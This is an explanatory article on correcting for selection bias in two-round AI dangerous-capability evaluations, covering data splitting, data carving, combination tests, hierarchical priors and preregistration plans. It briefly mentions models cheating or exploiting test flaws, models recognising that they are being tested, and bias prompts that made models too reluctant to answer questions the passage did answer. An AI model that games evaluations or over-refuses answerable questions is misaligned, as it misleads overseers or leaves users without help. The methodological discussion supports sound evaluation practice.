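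According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the biotechnology industry group BIO asked the FDA to explain when it expects companies to control false positives in the usual way and when this is optional. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* describes a more basic objection from the statistician Frank Harrell. He argues that combining Bayesian decisions with conventional error limits causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that a drug works rather than the long-run error rate of a procedure.

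#### What the agency asks of a borrowed prior

The FDA is stricter about using earlier studies than its position on error rates might suggest. In its draft, it says companies should review all the relevant evidence, including results that cast doubt on the drug, using criteria they fixed beforehand. They should list the sources they left out and why, and explain how they avoided picking the most favourable studies. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone on the team has seen the results of the trials they plan to borrow from.

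If evaluators followed up an exploratory score because it was the highest among 20 families, entering that score alone in the analysis would be preferential selection. To meet the FDA's standard, they would at least have to report the other 19 families and explain how the analysis accounts for them. Otherwise, they could not take the final probability at face value, because the prior would not accurately summarize what they knew.

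Companies should also simulate what happens if the old and new data conflict, and report the results with different amounts of borrowing. The agency notes that adaptive methods are common because they tend to have smaller errors in such conflicts, but require more choices, such as how quickly to reduce borrowing as the gap grows. It does not prefer one method for all cases. It also warns that reanalysing finished studies can fit the analysis to "random highs". An AI evaluator who rescored old transcripts after seeing which runs succeeded would run the same risk.

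#### Precedents

The FDA's most direct precedent for borrowing from an earlier trial of the same product is Rebyota, but it also cites two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. Supporting analyses for their use in children borrowed from trials in adults, after reviewers concluded that the disease works similarly in both groups, though it progresses differently.

Borrowing adult data for a children's trial shows why the agency usually wants some discounting. Adult results are often so strong that, at full weight, they would meet the standard for success before any child enrolled, and they could overwhelm whatever the children's trial found. Likewise, in the running example, 4 successes in 10 at full weight already give a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 20%, before the first confirmatory run.

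If analysts suspect that the earlier data are biased, the draft says they can add a term for the bias to the model instead of simply discounting the data. This shifts the old results as well as giving them less weight. The FDA says this might be suitable if there is reliable evidence of how large the bias is, or a suspicion that one exists. In an AI evaluation, calculating the winner's curse could provide evidence of the bias's size.

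## Correcting for selection directly

To add a bias term of the kind the FDA describes, evaluators would need to know how large the bias is. But the amount by which the winner's curse inflates a score depends on the family's true rate, which is what the evaluators are trying to find out. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct for selection without guessing the bias, mostly for genetics and drug trials. All of them would also work for a two-round AI evaluation, though they need different records of the exploratory round.

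### Data splitting

In data splitting, analysts use one part of the data to choose a question and only the other part to answer it. The evaluators in the example would choose the family from its exploratory score, then judge it only on the 6 successes in 40. The observed rate is then 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%.

This is valid because the exploratory runs influence which family gets a follow-up, but not how the follow-up turns out. For a given true rate *p*,

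P(follow-up result | *p*, family selected) = P(follow-up result | *p*).

The evaluators can therefore analyse the 40 runs as if they had picked the family before any testing. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, show how testing on the same data used for selection produces too many false positives. Suppose many research teams measure effects that are really zero, with a standard error of 1, and each team tests for significance only if its measurement is above 1 or below −1. A conventional test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but 16% of the tests the teams run are false positives. If each team ran its test on new data, the figure would be 5% again.

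The equation holds for any method of selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, consider this one of splitting's main advantages, because analysts can explore the first part of the data however they like without needing a special formula afterwards. An evaluator could choose a family because one transcript looked clever, and the analysis of the follow-up would be the same. The follow-up runs must be independent of the exploratory ones, so they should use fresh tasks if the old tasks happened to suit the model.

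### What splitting discards

Splitting wastes information, because the exploratory runs usually contain more than the evaluators used to choose the family. The evaluators used only the fact that the score was at least 4, but splitting also discards whether it was 4 or 9.

Fithian and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, for any test based on splitting the data, another valid test is at least as good and sometimes better. In their simplest example, analysts have two equally precise measurements and use the first to decide whether to continue. If the true value is so high that they were almost certain to continue, the first measurement is nearly as informative as the second. Leaving it out then makes the confidence interval about 41% longer than necessary.

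The loss can be much larger when most of the data are used for selection. Fithian and colleagues also simulated studies with 100 observations and 200 candidate variables, 7 of which had real effects. They used 75 observations to choose variables. When this step found all seven, tests on the other 25 observations detected the real effects 47% of the time. Tests that also used the information left over in the first 75 detected them 97% of the time.

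In the running example, only ten of the 50 runs are exploratory, and selection removes most of their information about *p*. Fisher information measures how sharply data distinguish between neighbouring values of *p*. The table shows how many fresh runs would provide as much Fisher information as the ten exploratory runs do, given that their score was at least 4.

| True success rate | Information left in the ten exploratory runs |
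|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 runs |
| 20% | 2.2 runs |
| 40% | 4.4 runs |
| 60% | 7.8 runs |

Near the threshold, discarding the exploratory round loses about as much information as dropping two follow-up runs, which makes the confidence interval roughly 3% longer. Evaluators who can do 42 follow-up runs instead of 40 would make up the loss without further mathematics. The case for using the leftover information is stronger when runs are hard to add, for example if an expert has to spend a day supervising each one, or when the exploratory round was larger than the follow-up.

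### Data carving

Data carving, the method that Fithian and colleagues propose, uses all the runs to answer the question but conditions on how the analysts chose it. In the example, the evaluators follow up a family only if its exploratory score *X* is at least 4. Anyone who hears that a family got a follow-up therefore already knows that *X* was 4 or more. Given that knowledge, the probability of a particular score *x* is

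P(*X* = *x* | *X* ≥ 4, *p*) = P(*X* = *x* | *p*) / P(*X* ≥ 4 | *p*), for *x* of 4 or more.

The division matters because the denominator depends on *p*. A family with a high true rate was likely to reach the cut-off without the luck that a family with a low rate needed.

If the true rate is 40%, the chance of exactly 4 successes in ten runs is 25.1%, and the chance of at least 4, the score needed for a follow-up, is 61.8%. So 41% of the families with this rate that get a follow-up have a score of exactly 4. If the true rate is 10%, the chances are 1.12% and 1.28%, so the share is 87%. Before conditioning on a follow-up, a score of 4 in 10 favours a rate of 40% over 10% by 25.1 to 1.12, or about 22 to 1. After conditioning, the ratio is 41 to 87, or about 0.47 to 1. A family with a 40% rate that gets a follow-up has usually scored above 4, so a score of exactly 4 is slight evidence for the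 lower rate.

Higher scores still count as evidence of capability:

| Exploratory score | Ratio for 40% over 10%, ordinary likelihood | Ratio after conditioning on selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 5 in 10 | 135 | 2.8 |
| 6 in 10 | 809 | 17 |

Conditioning divides every ratio in the table by 48, because a family with a true rate of 40% is 48 times as likely to reach the cut-off as one with a rate of 10%.

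A power prior would need a weight of about −0.25 to produce the reversal in the first row, but the weight must be from 0 to 1.

The follow-up enters at full weight, since its runs played no part in the selection. Apart from a constant, the conditional likelihood for both rounds is

[*p*^4 × (1 − *p*)^6 / P(*X* ≥ 4 | *p*)] × *p*^6 × (1 − *p*)^34.

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, this gives an average rate of about 16% and a probability of 0.22 that the rate exceeds 20%. The follow-up alone gives 0.26, so including the exploratory round lowers the probability.

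Carving does not always make it easier to declare a crossing than splitting does. For a given cut-off, the conditional likelihood depends on the total number of successes in the two rounds. If the evaluators declare a crossing when its probability is above one half, they need 12 successes across the 50 runs, compared with 10 if they pool the rounds without correction. A family that scored 4 in the exploratory round then needs 8 in the follow-up, the same as with splitting, while one that scored 6 needs 6.

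Without a follow-up, researchers have to condition on selection and draw their conclusions from the same data. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this can give extremely wide intervals when a result has barely met the selection rule. In the example, 4 successes in 10 runs give an uncorrected 95% interval of 12% to 74%. Conditioning on the cut-off widens the interval to 0% to 73%, so the exploratory round alone cannot rule out a negligible success rate.

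### Combination tests from drug trials

Drug companies sometimes test several doses, keep the most promising one and confirm it in a second stage of the same trial. They have the same problem as the evaluators, since the dose that did best in the first stage probably benefited from luck. A common solution is to calculate a p-value from each stage, correct the first for the number of doses tested, and combine the two.

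The method described in *Adaptive enrichment trials* converts each p-value into a score on the standard normal scale and takes a weighted sum:

*Z* = *w*1 × Φ⁻¹(1 − *P*1) + *w*2 × Φ⁻¹(1 − *P*2), with *w*1² + *w*2² = 1.

Here *P*1 and *P*2 are the p-values from the two stages, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a p-value of 0.5 into a score of 0 and one of 0.025 into 1.96. If there is no effect, the two scores are independent and standard normal. Because the squared weights add up to 1, *Z* is also standard normal, so analysts can look up its p-value in the usual way.

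*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting adaptive trials, gives the example of a trial that compared several doses of crofelemer, a drug for diarrhoea, with a placebo. After the first stage, the researchers continued with the best dose. For the final analysis, they combined the p-values from the two stages and kept the overall chance of a false positive at 2.5%.

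They achieved this with closed testing, in which analysts claim an effect for one treatment only if they can reject every joint hypothesis that includes it. The evaluators would therefore need to reject the hypothesis that the selected family is no better than a stated baseline, and also every hypothesis that it and some group of other families are all no better. The hypothesis covering all 20 families is the hardest to reject, so the result depends on whether they can reject that one.

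Suppose the evaluators had asked from the start whether any family has a true rate above 10%. The corrected *P*1 is then 0.23, the chance that at least one of 20 families with a rate of 10% reaches the cut-off. The follow-up gives a *P*2 of 0.21, the chance of at least 6 successes in 40 at a rate of 10%. If the evaluators weight each round by its number of runs, *w*1² is 0.2 and *w*2² is 0.8, which gives a *Z* of 1.07 and a combined p-value of 0.14.

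| Analysis of whether the rate is above 10% | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pooling both rounds, no correction | 0.025 |
| Combination test, no correction for 20 families | 0.042 |
| Combination test, corrected for 20 families | 0.14 |
| Follow-up alone | 0.21 |
| Data carving | 0.23 |

Without a correction, both ways of using the exploratory round would make this family look better than the baseline at the usual 5% level. None of the valid analyses is close to significant at that level. The test also provides no evidence for a threshold crossing, since the follow-up has a p-value of 0.84 against a baseline of 20%.

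Evaluators have to fix the weights before they see the results. If there is no effect and they choose whichever weights give the largest *Z*, a nominal 5% test produces a false positive about 11% of the time. They may still change the number of follow-up runs after the exploratory round, as long as they keep the original weights.

Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, offers a simpler form of carving that also combines p-values. If researchers report a result only when its p-value is below 0.05, dividing that p-value by 0.05 corrects for the selection. Sood applied this to 92 pairs of original and repeated psychology studies in which the original result was significant. The repeated studies alone gave 34 significant findings, and combining them with the corrected originals gave 47. The correction assumes that the significance cut-off was the only filter, and Sood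 notes that harsher selection than this in the original studies could explain part of the gain.

In the running example, this shortcut would weaken the test. A score of exactly 4 is the worst result that could have led to a follow-up, so its corrected p-value is 1. Fisher's method, which Sood uses, combines this with the follow-up's p-value of 0.21 to give 0.53.

### Two kinds of error guarantee

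The corrected combination test gives a lower p-value than carving because it treats getting a score of 4 as weak evidence. Carving conditions on the family having passed, so the pass itself adds no evidence.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue that this is a general weakness of conditioning. They treat selection and testing as one procedure and compare it with procedures that test all possible hypotheses from the start. For every method that selects and then conditions, one of these procedures rejects at least as many hypotheses with the same overall error rate. The proof is almost immediate, because a procedure that tests all the hypotheses can do everything the selective method does.

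Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees because an overall error rate can hide poor performance in the cases where selection went wrong. In one of their simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest, and they calculated 90% confidence intervals with a standard correction for the number of candidates. The intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate came out on top by chance.

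The choice depends on which errors matter to evaluators. A developer that wants few false alarms across its whole testing programme can use an overall guarantee. If a follow-up may delay a particular model, the people deciding will probably care more about the error rate among families that get a follow-up.

### Modelling every family

Evaluators can also apply a hierarchical model to the 20 families instead of to separate studies. They estimate a common distribution of true rates from all the families' results, then use it as the prior for each family. In the example, the families averaged 10%, so the evaluators might use a Beta(2, 18) prior. This has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and it puts about 8% of families above the 20% threshold.

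After 4 successes in 10 runs, the selected family's distribution becomes Beta(6, 24), with a mean of 20%. The prior counts as 20 runs and the exploratory score as 10, so the estimate moves two-thirds of the way from 40% towards the average of 10%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. After the follow-up, the distribution is Beta(12, 58), with a mean of about 17%.

| Method | Mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% | Follow-up successes needed |
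|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up alone, Beta(1, 1) prior | 17% | 0.26 | 8 |
| Data carving, Beta(1, 1) prior | 16% | 0.22 | 8 |
| Hierarchical model, Beta(2, 18) prior | 17% | 0.25 | 9 |
| Uncorrected pooling, Beta(1, 1) prior | 21% | 0.56 | 6 |

All three corrected analyses give a probability near a quarter, but for different reasons, so the nearly equal results in the table are partly a coincidence. The hierarchical model counts the exploratory runs in full, like a power prior with a weight of 1, and they raise the probability from 0.07 to 0.25. The result is still low because the other families make a high rate implausible beforehand.

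The model's stricter threshold of 9 successes instead of 8 reduces false alarms from 24% to 14% when the true success rate is 15%, but raises misses from 18% to 30% when the true rate is 25%.

The average of 10% comes from 200 runs, but the evaluators have much less evidence about how widely the true rates vary. If all families had the same rate, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points from luck alone. With Beta(2, 18), it would be about 11.3 points, and 20 scores are too few to tell these apart reliably. The final probability that the rate exceeds 20% depends on the prior, rising to 0.35 with a wider one, Beta(1, 9), and falling to 0.13 with a narrower one, Beta(4, 36).

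Evaluators also have to decide whether the families belong together. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) recounts an example about chemical yields from the statisticians George Box and George Tiao. Batches made by the same method probably have similar yields, so the average is a useful guide to each one, but yields from different methods may be barely related. Likewise, ten families of web attacks may be good guides to an eleventh, but an average over password guessing and network scanning is a poor reason to doubt a high score on browser exploits. Shrinking the score for an unusual ability towards the average for unrelated ones would make evaluators more likely to miss that ability.

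### The Bayesian dispute over selection

The hierarchical calculation contains no term for selection, so it would give the same answer if the evaluators had chosen the family at random and the family had happened to score 4 in 10. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is right.

Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it does not matter whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the data. For example, suppose one family in 20 has a true rate of 40% and the rest have 10%, so the odds for the higher rate are 1 to 19. An ordinary update on a score of 4 multiplies the odds by 22, to about 1.2 to 1.

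An analyst could also account for selection explicitly. Reaching the cut-off is 48 times as likely at the higher rate, so among families that get a follow-up, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in favor of the higher rate. A score of exactly 4 multiplies those odds by 0.47, which gives 1.2 to 1 again. The result is the same because selection changes both the prior and the likelihood, and the two changes cancel out.

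Yekutieli argues that they do not always cancel. In his example, students' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and their test scores equal their ability plus an error with the same spread. A college admits only students who score above zero. A professor there should predict an ability of 0.5 for a student who scored 1, the same as for a randomly chosen student with that score. Admission has removed many weaker students from the class, so getting in is evidence of a student's ability.

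If a school teacher makes predictions only for students who pass by scoring above zero, and every student in the class eventually passes, then a pass is no evidence of ability. Yekutieli conditions the likelihood on the pass but leaves the prior unchanged, and the prediction for a score of 1 falls to 0.10.

In exploratory testing, evaluators who test each of the 20 families once and follow up those that pass are like the professor, and Dawid's argument applies. If they keep rerunning one family until it passes, they are like the teacher, because even a weak family will pass eventually. The pass is then no evidence of capability, so the odds stay at the prior 1 to 19 until a score of 4 lowers them to about 1 to 41.

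Dawid's argument also requires a realistic prior for the families. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most striking measurements. With the true distribution of effects as the prior, 95% intervals contained 95% of the selected effects without correction for selection, compared with 65% under a flat prior. The Beta(1, 1) prior in the running example is also flat, although the 20 families averaged only 10%.

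When analysts know only the winner's score, the fact that it won also affects the estimate. Stephen Senn examined this in 2008, and *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives an exact formula for it. In one of Senn's examples, researchers test ten drugs from a class, and each drug's effect depends partly on the class and partly on the drug. The best drug scores 3.25. Analysts estimate its effect at 0.65 if they treat it as a drug chosen beforehand, but at 0.40 if they account for its being the best of ten, because the nine lower scores are evidence that the class as a whole is weaker. If analysts have all ten scores, they can put them into the model, and being told which drug won adds nothing.

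Ignoring selection can also make the estimate too low. Lu and Deng show that this happens if the errors have more in common than the true effects do. A faulty scorer that inflates every family's result could produce such errors. If the other families still scored low, a faulty scorer is a less likely explanation for the winner's high score.

Bradley Efron's approach, published in 2011, is to estimate the correction from the full set of scores. It uses Tweedie's formula, which for normally distributed measurements is

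estimated true value = score + error variance × slope of the log density of all scores at that point.

Among high scores, higher ones are usually rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. Analysts do not have to specify a prior, but they need enough scores to estimate the slope near the winner, which is realistic with thousands of genes but not with 20 task families.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the analysis includes. Evaluators need no separate correction for selection if the prior and the data cover everything they tried. If the analysis covers only the selected result, with a prior that ignores the rest, they have to condition on how that result was selected.

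### Where the methods break

Carving depends heavily on the selection rule. In the example, the evaluators had set the cut-off at 4 successes beforehand. If they had instead had no written rule and would have followed up a family with 3 successes about half the time, 4 would no longer be the lowest score that could lead to a follow-up, and the likelihood ratio for a 40% success rate over 10% would rise from 0.47 to 1.3. If they would always have followed up a score of 3, the ratio would be 1.9, and the final probability that the rate exceeds 20% would be 0.34, compared with 0.22 under the original cut-off. Asking the evaluators afterwards what they would have done may not help, since they already know the score.

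Human judgement is even harder to write as a rule. An expert may pick a family because the model recovered from a mistake in an unexpected way, or because a colleague had been worrying about that kind of attack. Sood's framework allows for probabilistic selection, such as a 50% chance of following up a given result, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Neufeld and colleagues think full conditioning is unlikely to suit unrecorded, improvised exploration. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (Rasines and Young, 2021) offers a way around this for normally distributed data. Analysts add artificial noise to the data before they explore, choose from the noisy version, and later use the information that the noise concealed. This works with any selection rule and usually wastes less information than splitting the data, but analysts have to set it up before anyone looks at the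 original data.

An unknown number of attempts affects the methods differently. The number of other families tested does not affect carving, provided that each family had to pass the same fixed cut-off. Repeated attempts on the selected family do affect it. For example, if the evaluators tried three equally good prompts on that family and reported the best score, the ratio falls from 0.47 to 0.24.

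The combination test requires the total number of attempts. The combined p-value is 0.14 for 20 attempts, 0.25 for 60 and 0.46 for 200. With 60 or more, the follow-up alone would have given a lower p-value. A hierarchical model overestimates the average if the evaluators forgot to log some of the families they tried, because people are more likely to forget failures. If there were another 20 unlogged families with no successes, the true average was 5% rather than 10%.

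Carving, combination tests and the hierarchical model also assume that both rounds measure the same success rate. Conditioning on selection does not correct for harder tasks in the follow-up. Evaluators who suspect both selection and a difference between the rounds could apply a discount weight to the conditional likelihood instead of the ordinary one, though this does not appear to be an established method. A weight of 0.5 would raise the ratio from 0.47 to 0.68, making a bare pass even weaker evidence for the lower rate.

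Splitting is the only one of these methods that needs no record of the exploratory round, but it relies entirely on the follow-up. It fails if evaluators treat the follow-up as another exploratory round. A family with a true rate of 15% has a 24% chance of reaching 8 successes in 40 runs, but a 43% chance if the evaluators find a reason to repeat a disappointing follow-up and report the better result.

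## What a follow-up fixed in advance must contain

A follow-up is a fair test of the selected family only if evaluators don't adjust its design to its results. They can ensure this by pre-specification, which means fixing and recording the test and its analysis before the results exist. If they leave a choice open, they may make it after seeing some of the scores, which would give the follow-up the same selection effect as the exploratory round.

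### The plan, item by item

The table shows what a plan for the running example could contain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

| Item | Entry in the running example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's success rate on this family is above 20% | Redefining the family around its successes |
| Checkpoint | The exact version name, or a hash of the model's files | Testing a different model by mistake |
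| Elicitation and budget | The full prompt, tools and scaffold, with limits on tokens, time and submissions | Adjusting the set-up until the score moves |
| Tasks | 40 new tasks, one run on each | Rewarding a set-up that suits only the old tasks |
| Scorer | The scoring code, or the judge model's version and prompt | Picking the rule that gives the preferred score |
| Refusals and cheating | Both count as failures, and the report also states how many there were | Deciding case by case |
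| Number of runs | 40 | Adding runs after a disappointing result |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees a score until all 40 runs have finished | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Discount weight | 0.25, with 0 and 0.5 as checks | Picking the weight that gives the preferred conclusion |
| Decision rule | Declare a crossing at 8 or more successes | Moving the bar |

At a discount weight of 0.25, it takes at least 8 successes to make a rate above 20% more likely than not. Evaluators should calculate this threshold beforehand and write it into the plan. If they chose the weight after seeing 7 successes, they could reach either conclusion.

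A model's public name is usually too vague for the checkpoint entry. Under Vaccaro's proposed template for experiments on AI agents, researchers would write "gpt-4-0125-preview", for example, rather than "GPT-4". They would also give the date of access or, for a model whose files are public, the hash and any quantization (rounding the model's internal numbers to save memory).

The stopping rule can affect the result more than evaluators expect. Suppose they check the score after every ten runs, up to 40, and stop as soon as it reaches 20%. A family with a true rate of 15% then has a 58% chance of reaching 20% at one of the four checks, compared with 24% if they check only after all 40 runs. Evaluators can still plan early checks to save money, but each check then needs a higher threshold.

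How refusals are counted could decide the result in the running example. If 10 of the 34 failures in the follow-up were refusals, the success rate would be 15% counting refusals as failures and 20% excluding them. Both figures can be useful, since the first describes the model with its safeguards and the second is closer to its underlying ability. Gringras faced a similar choice with answers his software could not read. A scaffold with simple tools lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when he counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out.

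Gringras's study also shows why the plan should name the scorer. He had registered a language model to judge refusals, but an earlier version of the study used the keyword search instead. That search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Because no plan can list every way a model might cheat, evaluators can list the shortcuts they know about and name the person who will rule on any others. That person should see the transcript of the disputed run but not the running total, so that they cannot know which ruling would push the result over the threshold. Gringras took a similar precaution by removing signs of the model and scaffold from responses before the judge scored them.

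### The log of exploratory attempts

The plan should come with a log of everything the evaluators tried in the exploratory round. Each entry should record the date, checkpoint, task family, prompt, budget, scorer and result, and whether the evaluators decided to pursue the finding. Without these entries, the evaluators cannot apply most corrections for selection.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers likewise report how many prompt versions they explored, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. She points out that trying 15 prompts before registering one is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment. But readers need to know that it happened, since the researcher may have picked the registered prompt because it gave the expected result.

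Ideally, the testing software should write the log automatically, since people may not count a small change of wording as an attempt. Evaluators should also enter their rule for choosing a follow-up in the log before exploration starts, because data carving depends on that rule.

### Published templates

Two templates from 2026, written for other kinds of research, cover much of this plan. Both rely on preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped plan with a registry before they collect data. Vaccaro's is for behavioural experiments, such as tests of how AI agents negotiate. Researchers using it state the model version, the history of pilot tests, the word-for-word prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If a language model scores the answers, they also specify its version and prompt, and what they will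 do when judges disagree. They label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt a short form for studies in which a language model labels texts. The original form comes from AsPredicted, a website where researchers file study plans in advance. In the adapted version, researchers define a valid answer, say how many times they will retry an invalid one, and set a rate of invalid answers above which they will abandon the model. Their criteria for choosing a model must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Evaluators could define a task family just as precisely, so that an outsider can tell whether a given task belongs to it.

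This template has no field for how much an earlier round should count, or for what happens if the model exploits a flaw in the test. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would have to add both. They may also have good reasons not to publish the whole plan, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers and published tasks could end up in training data. If so, they can publish a hash of the plan and show the full text to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

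Other documents deal with what evaluators report afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and lists what a report should contain, including preregistration, pilot runs, held-out tasks, and checks on whether the model recognised the test. The cards themselves combine published information about a benchmark, a model and its scores, but they do not record commitments made before the runs. Reuel and colleagues leave those to linked preregistration systems, because evaluators seldom publish such decisions and would have to fill in the fields by hand. They classify STREAM, an earlier reporting standard, as covering part of what a report needs.

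A good report cannot show when evaluators made their choices, but it lets a reader who has the plan check whether the evaluators followed it. Many published results leave out details needed for that check. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing.

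### A registered follow-up that became descriptive

Gringras's study is a useful example of how a planned follow-up can fall short of a confirmatory test, because it includes a small exploratory phase and a larger registered phase on the same question. He tested whether instructions to check an answer for bias change a model's accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks questions about short passages. Some passages contain the answer, and for the others the correct response is that the passage does not say. Gringras compared an ordinary answer with three four-step chains that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to look for bias. He repeated the experiment on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA with instructions to look for common misconceptions.

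In the exploratory phase, he used 50 items per condition and up to three models. He then registered four predictions and tested six models on 300 items from each benchmark, which gave 14,400 records. The table compares the effect of the most forceful instructions in the two phases where both have results.

| Benchmark and model | Exploratory phase, 50 items | Registered phase, 300 items |
|---|---|---|
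| BBQ, Claude Opus 4.6 | +4.0 points | −2.3 points |
| BBQ, DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 points | −12.3 points |
| BBQ, GPT-5.2 | −22.0 points | −13.0 points |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek V3.2 | +18.0 points | +12.0 points |

The largest exploratory effect, GPT-5.2's, shrank by 9 points, as expected from the winner's curse. But chance could explain all the differences between the phases. With 50 items, DeepSeek's 12-point fall on BBQ has a standard error of about 6 points, assuming its answers in the two conditions are independent.

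The later phase also gives a better idea of how the instructions work. They lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by up to 22 points for Mistral Large 2, which was not in the exploratory phase. When the passage contained the answer, the share of responses saying that it could not be determined rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The forceful instructions apparently made the models too reluctant to name a person.

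Gringras nevertheless calls this phase descriptive rather than confirmatory. The protocol called for fresh items, but all 600 items also appear in his main study. The protocol also excluded technical errors and unreadable answers, but the published figures count every record. He did not run the registered statistical tests. He notes that the exploratory phase had shaped the predictions, so it was less surprising when they came true.

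The missing tests are the most serious of these departures, because without them nobody can say whether the predictions passed. For example, the protocol set a margin of 3 points for the mildest instructions. Gringras reports that these instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 3.4 points. On TruthfulQA, they raised Llama 4's accuracy by 10.3 points. The unapplied exclusions may matter little, as only three records have an error flag, though the protocol would also have removed unreadable answers. The origin of the predictions is not a problem if the data are new, because a confirmatory round normally tests a claim that came from exploration.

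Registration still helped, because readers can compare the protocol with what happened. If Gringras had not registered a protocol, six models moving in the same direction on 300 items would have looked like confirmation.

### When the model is available before the plan

Preregistration works well in a drug trial because the patients' results do not exist when researchers file the plan. An AI model can answer questions at any time, so evaluators could run the whole test on Sunday and file the plan on Monday. The time stamp would prove that the plan existed on Monday, but not that the evaluators had yet to see the result. Thomas and colleagues see this as the main reason ordinary preregistration does not protect research on language models.

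The damage from such a rehearsal depends on which tasks the evaluators use. Rehearsing on other tasks is further exploration. It may lead them to a better prompt, but any lucky successes won't carry over to the confirmatory tasks. If they rehearse on the confirmatory tasks themselves, they may already know most of the result, since a model often succeeds and fails on the same tasks when it is run again.

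Suppose the family's true success rate is 15%, and the model gives the same result on a task every time. The evaluators secretly try five different sets of 40 tasks and file a plan that uses the highest-scoring set. The chance that this set contains at least 8 successes is 75%, compared with 24% for a single set. When they carry out the plan exactly as filed, they will get the same score. The evaluators therefore need to show that nobody had run the model on these 40 tasks before they filed the plan, which is easier than showing that nobody had used the model at all.

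One remedy is to have other people write the tasks and withhold them until the evaluators have filed the plan, so that the evaluators cannot rehearse on them. The writers should draw the exploratory and follow-up tasks at random from one pool. If they have to write new tasks later, they should not see which exploratory tasks the model solved, because they may then write more of the same kind.

For some capabilities, evaluators can use tasks that nobody could have written before the plan was filed. For a hacking test, they might commit to using the first 40 software flaws of a given type and severity disclosed after the filing date. OpenAI's test of Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws suggests that this is practical. However, 40 flaws could take too long to appear before a release, and the plan would need clear rules about which flaws qualify.

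A third party could also hold the tasks and run the whole test. This protects against rehearsal and selective reporting, provided the third party publishes the result whatever it is. But outsiders may know less about how to get the model to perform its best, so the developer can give them its exact configuration and a few practice tasks to check that it works. Independent runs are rare in published evaluations. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. The developer and the third party should therefore agree beforehand whose set-up counts.

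The company that runs a model can also keep access logs of every request, which an auditor could search for confirmatory tasks submitted before the filing date. This would work fairly well for outside evaluators who use the developer's service. It would be less convincing for a developer testing its own model, unless an outsider can check that the log is complete. Evaluators who have a copy of the model's files can run it on their own computers and leave no record with the developer.

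Evaluators can seal the scoring code by filing its hash with the plan. Anyone who later receives the code can check that its hash matches the filed one. A match proves that nobody changed the code after filing, but the evaluators could have tuned it on the same tasks before then. Sealing the code is therefore useful mainly when the evaluators have not seen the tasks.

These measures take time, and a small team may have time for only one. Withholding the tasks is probably the best choice, because it directly prevents rehearsal that would spoil the test.

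### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues solve the access problem by waiting for a model that does not yet exist. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, file it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This is meant to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

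Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written, and a result counted as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day is lower about half the time, and a result counted as hacked if a model picked it at least 53% of the time.

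Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration gave a false result, they checked whether it gave one again on the next model released. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacked results on the peer reviews (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 on the food diaries (72.7%, 58% to 84%). The intervals are wide because the samples are small.

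They also followed their own protocol, which they filed on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had given false results on the model released just before the filing, and six of them gave no false results on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true rate at which false results don't recur could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

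On the food diaries, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration gave a false result. A configuration that had just given a false result gave another on the next model 27% of the time, barely above that base rate, so most of these hacked results were probably luck. On the peer reviews, the base rate was 12% and the repeat rate was 26%, which suggests that some configurations pushed several models towards the same wrong answer.

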